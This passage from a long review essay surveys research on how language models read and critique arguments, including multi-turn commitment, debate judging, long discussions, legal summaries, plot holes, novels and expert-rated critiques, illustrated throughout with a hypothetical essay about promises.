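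Even without the passage, the models still had the premises, so a good score could come from a local inference instead of memory. For example, one question concerns the experience machine, an imaginary device that guarantees maximum pleasure and cuts its user off from reality. The premises are that refusing the machine would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, and that refusing it is not irrational. Anyone can infer that something else matters, even without having heard of the machine. The passage also contains other claims that a model may list as additional conclusions, which lowers F1 even if the right conclusion is among them.

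The passages in this benchmark also never contradict what a model remembers, since the reference answer is the standard argument. A model that ignored the passage and recited the standard argument would score well. To test whether familiarity overrides the text, researchers would have to alter the passage, as Jang and colleagues altered their puzzles. The altered passage could, for example, describe the experience machine and then conclude, contrary to the standard argument, that refusing it is irrational.

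One of the published examples, about promises, shows how the status of a claim can disappear. According to the encyclopedia, some consequentialists *can* hold that false belief is bad in itself, which would partly explain why breaking promises is wrong. The reference conclusion is an outright claim that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. In a follow-up experiment, most scores rose when models were instructed to leave out phrases such as "critics argue that". Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of reconstruction, but the benchmark rewards models for discarding the claim status that a commitment record keeps.

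All twelve models recovered premises better than conclusions, scoring about 0.08 higher on average. Kierans and colleagues suggest this is because premises can be found locally, while a conclusion depends on combining several of them. The format of the answers also affected scores. Models often listed three to six conclusions where the reference had one, and telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply raised its score from 0.51 to 0.66. The marks, which were assigned by a model, matched a human marker's only moderately, and no people took the test for comparison.

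### Answering before all the facts are in

Early commitment is easiest to study in conversation, because a researcher can see when a model first gives an answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split ordinary instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes until he has 60. The split version first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the facts one at a time. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

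The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries. On average, models scored 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when they received it all at once. When a single message listed all the pieces, models kept 95% of the score they got with the whole instruction, so splitting it had not lost much information. Scores dropped in the conversations even though the scoring method favored them. The 2026 conference version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* explains that a model could answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt.

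In mathematics and programming, models scored 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, because the models decided when to answer and may have waited more often on easier problems. Program length also suggests that models keep old assumptions. The correct programs they eventually wrote in these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete instruction.

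Repeating all the pieces in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 on the split version and 76.6 with the repetition, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list with no prior conversation. The earlier exchange apparently lowered the score somewhat even when the last message contained everything the model needed.

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether the harm comes from the model's own replies. Three models answered 48 mathematics problems split across messages, once with their earlier replies left in the conversation and once with only the user's messages. Keeping the replies reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral 7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama 4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, which could be due to chance. Mistral tended to keep asking for more information after the last fact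 had arrived, rather than answer too early, so it seems to have repeated its earlier behaviour instead of sticking to an earlier answer.

In a different experiment, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the order of the information in *Clarification Is Not Correction*. In their example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes that this means a board meeting, then learns that the memo should explain to engineers why a launch failed. It adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone suited to a board. On 290 tasks of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 55.4% to 45.7%.

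Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the clarifications were short, explicit and recent. Lin and colleagues caution that such differences can overlap with a general preference for recent text, but that preference should have helped when the clarification came last. A more serious weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro was both tested and used to grade the test.

Newer models have improved somewhat. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that when Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop was 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Training can reduce the drop much further. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B to wait for missing information raised its accuracy on split tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%. The weakness is therefore not a fixed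 limit of the design, at least for instructions that start out incomplete.

### How a finished text differs from a conversation

In a conversation, a model has to write before it has read everything, and its own replies become part of what it reads next. A critic of the promise essay has all twelve pages before starting to write. The nearest equivalent in Laban and colleagues' experiment is the single message that lists every piece, and there performance fell by only about 5%. This is evidence against early commitment having a large effect when models read finished texts.

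This evidence is limited, though, because Laban and colleagues wrote the pieces so that they could appear in almost any order after the first. None of them cancels another, whereas page 8 of the promise essay cancels the thesis on page 1. When a user supplied a German document for translation two sentences at a time, the models did about as well as with the whole document, because each new pair of sentences left the earlier translations intact. Laban suspects that users who change their minds, much as the essay's writer does, would cause larger drops in performance than the ones his team measured.

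A model that generates language processes each token using only the tokens before it, even when it is given a finished text. Its reading of page 1 therefore can't depend on page 8, and it can correct a misreading only while processing later tokens. Linguists study such misreadings on a small scale with garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong analysis. In "While the woman was eating the soup boiled over", the soup at first appears to be what she is eating. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) reports that the wrong analysis can persist in a model after the rest of the sentence has ruled it out. People also retain such misreadings, and findings about single sentences may not hold for essays.

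A model can also commit to an answer while it is reasoning about a text. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measured which of a few possible answers a model favoured before it stated one, and found that the preference could settle early, sometimes on a wrong answer. However, a simple rule for detecting when a preference had settled often declared it settled too soon, and the model later switched to another answer.

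This would be simple to test on the promise essay. One group of runs would give the model pages 1 to 5, ask for a provisional critique, and then supply the rest. A second group would supply the same pages in the same two messages but ask for a critique only at the end. If the exceptions critique appeared more often in the first group, writing the provisional critique would be the cause. People who discuss a paper with a model section by section already do something like what the first group tests.

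### Standard arguments and standard faults

The effect of expectations about the task is harder to isolate, because a request for a critique legitimately calls for objections. The largest relevant study, *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), is about writing. It compared the arguments in essays that people and five models (from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families) wrote on the same questions. The human essays came from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 61 in the *Boston Review*, a magazine that publishes longer pieces.

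A further model extracted the main argument from each essay and rated how far each pair of arguments overlapped. An argument counts as unique if it doesn't substantially overlap with any other in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in a sample of fixed size. For an argument with d matches in a group of n, and a sample of m that includes it, the chance of finding no match is

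C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, two of the nine human writers argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but give up the pursuit of sterility. In a sample of five, each of these two arguments has a 50% chance of being unique. All five models made that same argument, so none of theirs is.

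| Group of arguments | Unique among people | Unique among models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments in essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |

Some of this difference comes from the study's design. The researchers chose one representative main argument from each model's several essays, which removed variation within a model, but they counted every human writer separately. Editors also have a reason to invite contributors who disagree. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a varied set of essays, between 45% and 82% of its main arguments were unique, but a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments people had made.

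None of these experiments involved reading an argument. Applying their results to critics requires assuming that a model asked for an objection draws on a similarly narrow stock of objections, and then reads the text to fit the objection. That is plausible for the promise essay, since "ignores exceptions" is one of the first objections almost anyone would raise to a rule. Researchers could test this directly by collecting critiques of many different essays and counting how often the same objection appears, and how often the essay has already answered it.

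*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives a more direct example, in which a model reads the same argument with and without a reason to expect faults. Claude Opus 4.7 received a sound business argument that rejected a choice between keeping old customers and winning new ones. In ten attempts it never asserted that the argument was flawed, and it praised the writer for rejecting a false choice. The researchers then added saved notes from earlier conversations in which a user had asked for harsh criticism of their arguments, and the model asserted a flaw with each of the ten notes tested. In the published example, it called the rejection of the false choice a straw man because the writer had not shown that anyone proposed the choice. Only the expectation of faults changed, though this is a single argument selected as an illustration.

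Without such a prompt, models seem to find too few faults. *RPCBench* (2026) asked 11 models for recommendations, with half of the requests resting on a false premise. The models wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound requests and missed the false premise in about half of the flawed ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that models checking another model's answer endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. When they did reject a right answer, they usually made up a plausible explanation. A general habit of finding fault therefore can't explain the exceptions critique, though a specific request for criticism still might.

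Expectation and familiarity can also work together. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly solved a geometry problem by counting 17 circles. The model reviewing it had a reason to look for an error, and it cited a well-known theorem to argue that there must be fewer circles. The theorem concerns the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of any triangle. The first model then changed its answer to 7.

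### When relying on the familiar reading is an error

One could defend the models by arguing that a familiar reading is usually right. Most texts that look like a standard argument are one, and a reader who started from scratch each time would waste effort and make new mistakes. Given the riddle scores that Fascendini and colleagues report, models would beat people on any mixture of riddles in which fewer than about 54% were altered, and hardly any riddles are altered outside an experiment. Kim and colleagues also found that 77% of the models' main arguments in the *New York Times* debates substantially overlapped with one that a person had made, so the models' standard arguments were mostly reasonable.

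Weakening the habit can also make a model less accurate on the original problems. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short, its accuracy on altered competition problems rose from 33% to 54% among attempts that noticed the condition, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 75% to 31%.

Starting from the familiar reading is therefore reasonable, as it was for the reader who began with odds of 95 to 5. The model makes an error if it keeps that reading when the text contains enough evidence against it, such as the open concession on page 8 of the promise essay. If the evidence is balanced, it is a mistake to present one reading as settled. *The LALA Benchmark* includes an exchange in which someone promises a lot of backstory and a friend answers, "Drop the lore man." The friend could be asking to hear the story or to skip it. Models often chose one meaning without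 mentioning the other.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model critiques papers, because people don't ask for critiques of a random sample of texts. An author who submits a paper usually believes that it departs from the standard view somewhere, and wants to know whether that departure works. A model that mistakes the paper's argument for the standard view may describe most of the pages correctly and still be useless on the one point that matters to the author.

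### What poor integration alone would explain

Some of these results could occur without any pull towards a familiar reading. A model that gave too little weight to the words "permanently infertile" would be left with the ordinary rabbit puzzle, and its wrong answer would look like a preference for Fibonacci. Poor integration could also explain many of the errors on altered mathematics problems and why models missed subtle changes to literary passages.

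This explanation does not account for a model that discusses the condition and then argues that the condition must be a typo. The cowboy riddle is also hard to explain this way, because ignoring the word "Monday" gives a model no reason to think that Friday is a horse, an idea that has to come from memory.

Poor integration could explain much of the drop in performance in conversations. When models summarised documents that had arrived over eight messages, 20% of their citations went to documents in the last message, compared with 8% for those in the second or third. The results with repeated facts and deleted replies point more towards commitment, but leaving the replies in also makes a conversation longer, and irrelevant text can weaken a model's use of what it has read. Lin and colleagues' experiment is less open to that objection because it changed the order of the information. In *The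 Memory Trap*, the models' reading of the same business argument changed with the notes, which a general failure to integrate the argument can't fully explain. Poor integration can't explain *Argument Collapse*, since the models had no argument to read.

Rewriting the promise essay could help separate the causes. Researchers could replace promising with an invented practice that appears in no other text, while keeping every supposition and concession. If models then stopped ignoring the exception, familiarity would be the likely cause. Researchers could also ask some models to state the author's final thesis and others to criticise it. If models state the narrower thesis correctly when asked for the thesis but attack the broader one when asked for a critique, they have taken in page 8 well enough to report it, and the request for a critique has caused the error.

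## Tests on whole novels, debates and court opinions

Most of the experiments described so far used texts that researchers had altered or assembled. In ordinary use, people also ask models to judge a debate, summarise a court opinion or answer questions about a book. These texts are at least as long as the promise essay, and related passages are often many pages apart. Debates are the most similar to that essay in subject, because later speakers try to change what the audience thinks of earlier claims.

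### Judging competitive debates

In a British Parliamentary debate, four teams, two for the motion and two against, give a total of eight speeches of about seven minutes each. The teams have 15 minutes to prepare and no internet, so they rely more on principles and plausible scenarios than on statistics. Judges rank the teams and score each speech from 50 to 100. To do this well, the judges must notice which points later speakers answered and which they did not answer.

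*DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on transcripts of 32 such debates. Each model read the official judging manual and a whole debate, then predicted the teams' ranking and scores. All three models placed teams about one position away from their true rank on average. That is close to guessing, since a random order of four teams is off by an average of 1.25 positions per team.

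The models' scores for speeches were within five points of the judges' scores about 70% of the time. This is also unimpressive, because the judges' scores averaged 80.25, with a standard deviation of only 2.69. Someone who gave every speech 80.25 without reading it would be within five points at least 71% of the time, whatever the distribution, and about 94% of the time if the scores followed a bell curve. But a model could follow a debate perfectly and still spread its scores more widely than judges do. The rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on the scale, although a second panel of judges would also disagree somewhat with the first.

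The length of these debates is unclear. Tiwari and colleagues give an average of 11,904 words per speech, which would mean speaking at 1,700 words a minute. The number is plausible for a whole debate. If that is what it measures, the judging manual, at more than 18,000 tokens, makes up about half of the model's input, and poor results may partly reflect trouble applying the manual.

Debaters also argue for a side the organisers assign, so they have little reason to concede a point or narrow their thesis. A debate is therefore a good test of whether a model notices answers to objections, but a poor test of whether it notices when a speaker withdraws a claim.

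### How a reply restores an attacked claim

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, compared models with a formal theory of how arguments affect one another. The theory represents a debate as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack or support. A method called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate) then calculates a strength between 0 and 1 for every argument. In this study, every argument starts at 0.5. An argument that nobody attacks or supports stays there, and one that has only attackers ends with

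strength = 0.5 × (1 − strength of first attacker) × (1 − strength of second attacker) × …

The promise essay can illustrate this. Its original thesis meets the objection about the drowning child, and the author could have replied, but didn't, that the friend at lunch has tacitly released the promiser.

| Argument | Thesis alone | With the objection | With the objection and the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
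| Thesis | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 |
| Objection | – | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 |
| Reply | – | – | 0.5 |

The reply never mentions the thesis, but it weakens the objection and so restores half of what the thesis lost. A second reply of the same strength would raise the thesis to about 0.44. To judge the thesis correctly, a reader has to work out how the reply affects the objection and how that in turn affects the thesis, which is a simple case of meso-level structure.

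Supporting arguments raise a claim's strength in a similar way. If a claim has both attackers and supporters, QuAD calculates one strength from each group and takes the average. As a result, even a worthless supporting argument can strengthen a claim. Suppose that nobody replies to the objection, but someone offers a supporting argument with a strength of 0. The supporters' half of the calculation then gives 0.5, the attackers' half gives 0.25, and the thesis rises to 0.375, as much as it gained from a good reply. This makes QuAD a questionable standard for models to meet.

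The graph also can't show that the promise essay's writer accepts the objection and changes her thesis. Strength measures how well a claim survives criticism, but a writer can still hold a weak claim or give up a strong one. A commitment record therefore has to show which claims the writer still holds, which QuAD leaves out.

Sanayei and colleagues gave models the arguments as a numbered list, without the arrows, and had them rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. The arguments came from 19 short debates on DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against various proposals, and from the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors argue over a murder case. The table averages the results of four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with QuAD's ranking, and guessing would give 0. The last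 column gives the F1 score for identifying the arrows themselves.

| Debate | Number of arguments | Correlation, simple instruction | Correlation, with three worked examples | Arrows found, with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

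Models did better on the shorter debates, but length may not be the reason, since the three acts also differ in what the jurors discuss. When models had to reason step by step without examples, they were slightly worse at finding the arrows in the shortest act (0.33) than in the longest (0.41).

The order of the arguments also mattered. When the researchers rearranged them without changing the graph and retested Llama 3 70B with the three examples, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the flow of a conversation than on the structure of the argument. People probably do too, because a juror's reply is much harder to understand when it no longer follows the remark it answers.

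The models may have understood the debates despite the low correlations. QuAD doesn't measure how good each argument is, so a foolish remark that nobody answers scores 0.5, twice as much as a sensible thesis with one unanswered objection. The instructions were to rank arguments by "logical strength" as well as by attacks and supports, so a model that followed them literally would match QuAD's ranking less closely. The worked examples may have helped partly by showing what the researchers meant, as examples did in the earlier test of the word "otherwise".

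### Online discussions of 73,000 tokens

*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of this kind, uses 94 complete online discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The median discussion is about 73,000 tokens long, roughly nine times the length of the promise essay. Twenty contributors wrote 1,462 multiple-choice questions with four options each. To answer one of them, a model must find where the longest chain of replies in a discussion of middle-class alienation turns from class and privilege to how companies distribute wages. Searching for words such as "class" or "wages" doesn't help, because they occur throughout the discussion.

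The best of 18 models, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 63.0% of the questions correctly when the researchers told it to eliminate wrong options first. Five human readers averaged 72.4%. The table shows how two of the models scored on each type of question, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| What the question is about | Claude Opus 4.7 | With reasoning | GPT-5 | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
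| One comment in its immediate context | 74.5 | 79.4 | 61.8 | 67.9 |
| A reply and the comment it answers | 65.2 | 71.9 | 68.5 | 80.9 |
| How positions are distributed across part of the discussion | 49.1 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 44.3 |
| How an exchange changes over time | 67.0 | 70.8 | 58.9 | 49.7 |
| One participant's stance across several comments | 54.1 | 65.6 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Differences between branches of the discussion | 50.0 | 59.3 | 53.4 | 58.5 |

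*Percentage correct. The types have different numbers of questions, so a column's average differs from the model's overall score.*

Both models were better at the first two types, which are the most local, than at comparing branches or describing how positions are distributed. This roughly fits the idea that models lose track of structure between the sentence and the overall topic. But Claude had less trouble with questions about change over time, which are closest to the changes of status in an essay, than with most of the others. GPT-5 had more trouble with them, and step-by-step reasoning made its answers to them worse.

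Liu and colleagues also tested the models on only the part of each discussion that contained the evidence. Average accuracy across all 18 models rose from 43.9% to 55.0%. This eliminated only about a fifth of the errors, so length and the difficulty of finding the right passage can't explain most of them. In the remaining errors, the models chose the wrong interpretation even though they had been given the relevant comments. This agrees with the tests on single sentences and paragraphs, in which models often misjudged what a passage was for.

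The human score is surprisingly low. When the researchers checked the questions, a second trained contributor chose the question writer's answer 91% of the time, and the researchers then removed most of the questions on which the two had disagreed. The five readers may have had less practice with such questions, or may have grown tired, since 73,000 tokens is the length of a short novel. Claude scored nine points below these readers, who were themselves far from perfect. The study's GPT and Gemini models date from 2025, so newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

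### What summaries of court opinions leave out

Court opinions contain a lot of background and relatively little argument. In a collection of 1,049 Canadian cases, sentences that state a legal issue, a reason or a conclusion make up under 8% of the text but about two thirds of the expert-written summaries. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, used this collection and 40 papers on computer graphics to test which parts of an argument models omit. They asked eight small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, for a summary of a given length, without saying what it should include. Another model then broke the important arguments into single facts and checked whether each was present, missing or wrong in the summary.

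On a sample of 100 opinions, the best model, Qwen 2.5 14B, covered 68% of the facts in an average argument. Across all the arguments, it left out 36% of the facts and misstated 2%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, so today's leading models may leave out less. The experts' summaries scored 99%, but this isn't a fair comparison, because those summaries seem to have determined which arguments counted as important. The papers allow a better comparison, because annotators had rated the importance of each sentence separately. By those ratings, human summaries covered 84% of the important content and the best model covered 80%.

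Elaraby and Litman matched the summaries to the most similar sentences in each document and found that the models had drawn mainly on its beginning and end. In the court opinions, the models also tended to cover less when the important arguments came later, although the correlations were weak (between −0.14 and −0.37) and some could be due to chance. The researchers found no such tendency in the papers. Models also covered a court's conclusions better than its issues and reasons, even when the researchers compared passages of similar length and position.

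A summary of the promise essay that followed these patterns would probably give both versions of the thesis but leave out the concession that connects them, so the author would seem to contradict herself.

### What a plot hole shares with a broken argument

Summaries of stories can go wrong in the same way. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025), which tests whether models can detect plot holes, gives an example from a fairy tale. In the tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon gives chase while he should still be asleep.

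"Finding Flawed Fictions" studies plot holes called continuity errors, defined as statements whose negation follows from the rest of the story. To create one, the researchers used a model to find a fact in the first act and rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false, then attached the rewritten later acts to the original beginning. People checked that the result was inconsistent. The models being tested had to classify each story as containing an error or not, so guessing would be right half the time.

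| | Short stories (731 words on average) | Longer stories (2,703 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 63% | 45% |
| Nine students of English, on 50 stories | 76% | – |

The best model matched the students on the short stories, but every model was close to guessing on the longer ones, and even these are shorter than the promise essay. More reasoning rarely helped. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often chose the wrong location for the plot hole and kept generating arguments for it. All of the models tested are from 2025 or earlier. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which used the same stories to train models, reports that performance before training was only slightly above 50%.

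Finding a plot hole, like finding a flaw in an argument, requires comparing passages that may be far apart. Checking sentences in pairs isn't enough. When Ahuja and colleagues used a program that looks for contradictions between any two sentences, it was right only 53% of the time, largely because sentences that seem to conflict can be consistent in context. Pages 1 and 8 of the promise essay seem to conflict in the same way.

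Claims in stories also have something like a status, because a character may lie or bluff, and what he says then isn't a fact of the story. Models often mistook lies and bluffs for plot holes. They also read rules too strictly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, reported a contradiction when a character who had declared that he would "not try any suit more than once" went on to try several different suits. The students made few mistakes of this kind and mostly overlooked details.

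But a storyteller doesn't take back earlier events. If the dragon is asleep and later awake, something must have woken him, whereas an essayist can change her thesis simply by deciding that an objection is right. In the promise essay, "only outcomes matter" on page 4 would count as a continuity error if we ignored the claim's status, because the rest of the essay implies that it is false. Many bad arguments also contain no contradiction. An essay's claims can all be consistent while its reasons are too weak to support the conclusion, and a test for plot holes would not detect this weakness.

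### Questions about whole novels and screenplays

In 2024, models struggled with questions about whole books that people found easy. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), readers of recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same events. A model read the entire book, judged each claim separately, and scored only if it got both right. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. GPT-4o, the best model, managed 55.8%, while people who had read the books labelled 97.4% of single claims correctly. GPT-4-Turbo scored 40.2%, although it had a perfect score on a test of finding a planted sentence in a text of similar length.

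An example on the NoCha test's website involves a "reagents key" found in a wooden chest. The true claim is that a character cannot work out what type of portal the key opens. It opens none, because it is really the cure for a poison. A reader who remembers only the earlier passages will think it is a key.

The models did better on pairs that a reader could settle from one or two sentences (59.8%) than on pairs that required the whole book (41.6%). This is one of the few direct comparisons of local and global reading on the same texts. However, Karpinska and colleagues classified only 121 pairs this way, and about 15 of those could be settled from one or two sentences.

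Hamilton and colleagues tested models on 40 novels and avoided the need for human answers by comparing each model with itself. A model summarised each chapter of a novel separately, gave the location of every character, and estimated how much time had passed. It then did the same for the whole book at once, and the researchers measured how similar the two sets of answers were.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models was stable beyond 64,000 tokens, but the results vary a lot by task. GPT-4.1's summaries were as consistent for novels of more than 128,000 tokens (0.82 out of 1) as for the shortest ones (0.80). Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model, fell from 0.72 on the shortest novels to 0.16 on those between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Of the three tasks, tracking locations is the closest to keeping a commitment record, because each move replaces an earlier entry. No model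 scored above 0.27 on it at any length, so models had trouble with it well before the context became long. The scores measure whether two answers agree, not whether either is correct, so a model that misread every chapter consistently would score well. The version published in 2026 still covers the same seven models.

*STAGE* (2026) uses 151 English and Chinese screenplays, averaging about 30,000 words, to study how models keep records. The models tested include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At successive points in a script, a model updates a description of one character's goals, knowledge and relationships, starting either from a corrected version of the previous description or from the one it wrote itself, depending on the condition. *STAGE* notes that "evidence accumulates, but state validity does not", meaning that a later scene can cancel what an earlier one established.

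In *STAGE*, models that worked from their own descriptions of earlier scenes gradually dropped earlier developments without any sign that something was missing. The descriptions replaced the scenes, so the models had nothing to check them against. A model that writes a commitment record before it criticises an essay could lose parts of the argument in the same way, so it should keep the essay in the context window alongside the record. Even that may not be enough, since the models' answers to questions that spanned several scenes were still unreliable when they had all the relevant scenes.

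### Separating length, difficulty and memory

When texts were not written as tests, longer ones usually differ from shorter ones in more than length. The longer stories that Ahuja and colleagues used are all fairy tales from a different collection, while the shorter ones include myths and historical fiction. Long novels tend to have more characters and subplots than short ones. Comparing models is also difficult. In *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about full-length novels, each model answers only questions about books that fit into its context window, so a model with a larger window is tested on longer books.

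Models covered the arguments in the computer graphics papers better than those in the court opinions, even though the papers are longer, averaging about 6,500 words to the opinions' 4,400. Nearly three quarters of the text in the papers belongs to an argument, so almost any summary will include some of it. In the opinions, the model has to recognise the few sentences that matter. A twelve-page philosophy essay is more like the papers in this respect, but a model may miss one sentence that narrows the thesis as easily as it misses a reason in a court opinion.

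Memory is harder to rule out. *Twelve Angry Men* is a famous play, and a model may know how the jurors' argument ends without having followed it. When Hamilton and colleagues gave models only the title and author of each novel, summary scores fell by about a third, and scores for estimating how much time passes in the story didn't fall. They call this limited evidence of memorisation, but the models still got a substantial part of their summary score without the text.

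Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing characters' names. *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia's comparison of ten models, uses questions about novels whose main characters have new names. But when Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo excerpts from such novels, it recognised the originals and identified the changed names. Karpinska's team used recent books instead, which works only until developers train new models on text about those books.

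What a model learned in training about a famous novel is usually correct, as it was for the standard moral arguments that Kierans and colleagues used. A model could therefore score high on well-known books by relying on that training instead of the text it is given, the same habit that makes it misread the promise essay.

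## Expert ratings of how well models judge critiques

A reader who has followed the promise essay to the end still has to judge which objections to it are good. This judgment is harder to test than the ability to find a plot hole, because careful readers can disagree about the answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had specialists rate critiques and then measured how closely models' ratings matched. They later named the dataset LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation.

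### Position texts, critiques and ratings

Each item in LMCA has a text arguing for a position, a critique of that text, and one or more expert ratings of the critique. The 2025 version had 442 positions and 951 rated critiques, 478 of them written by models. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Cooper and colleagues call such questions conceptual, meaning that nobody can look up the right answer or point to an accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by considering arguments. For example, nobody can establish whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but people can often agree on how good an objection to it is, especially if they know what the theory's defender has already said.

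In the researchers' example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob objects that the rightness of an act seems to depend on more than its results. In the trolley problem, many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone into its path to save five. He also objects that the theory does not work well with infinite amounts of well-being, since adding to an infinite total does not make it larger.

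Both objections are sensible if Alice has not dealt with them. But if she has already discussed the theory's counterintuitive results, merely stating the first becomes a weak critique. If she defends utilitarianism only for a finite world, the second becomes nearly irrelevant. A sentence from Alice can change how strong Bob's objection is even if his wording stays the same, just as page 8 of the promise essay changes how strong the exceptions critique is. The researchers used this example only to illustrate their reasoning and did not test models on it.

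The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, and clarity is how well a reader can work out its meaning after some effort. "Dead weight" is the share that contributes nothing to the argument, and "single issue" is whether the critique keeps to one point. For the overall rating, raters multiply centrality by strength, then adjust the result for insight, clarity and errors.

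The multiplication follows from the definitions. If refuting the attacked claims would refute a proportion *c* of the position, and the critique refutes a proportion *s* of those claims, the critique refutes a proportion *c* × *s* of the position. Suppose that, in a position, X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and Z follows from either, so Z is 75% likely. If X is false, the probability of Z falls by a third, to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of one third. If the critique halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is one sixth.

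The product is also useful in practice because raters often divide the credit differently. One position is that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it frees them from voting strategically. The critic describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she still has to think strategically. Four experts rated this critique.

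| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden disagree a lot about centrality and strength, but multiplying the two ratings gives almost the same result for each rater. Finnveden may have read the critique as attacking a narrower claim, which it refutes almost completely. Raters often differ in this way, so the researchers never score a model on centrality or strength alone.

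The rubric also covers critiques of claims that the author does not make. In one of its examples, an author writes that an AI that remembers everything is potentially dangerous, and a critic replies that such an AI is not necessarily dangerous. The reply may be strong against the claim it attacks, but it has very low centrality because the author made a weaker claim. The exceptions critique of the promise essay has the same fault. It is highly central to the thesis of page 1, but the author no longer holds that thesis, so its centrality under the rubric is close to 0. A rater who had lost track of page 8 would rate its centrality close to 1.

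Raters must also read positions fairly literally. Suppose an author claims only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another. A critic who replies that the first system elects more extreme candidates gets 0 for centrality, because the author never claimed that it was better overall. This rule excludes many of the unstated commitments that Walton calls the dark side of a commitment set. It probably makes the ratings more consistent, but critics of real essays often have to argue about such commitments.

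### An "ought" inside a belief

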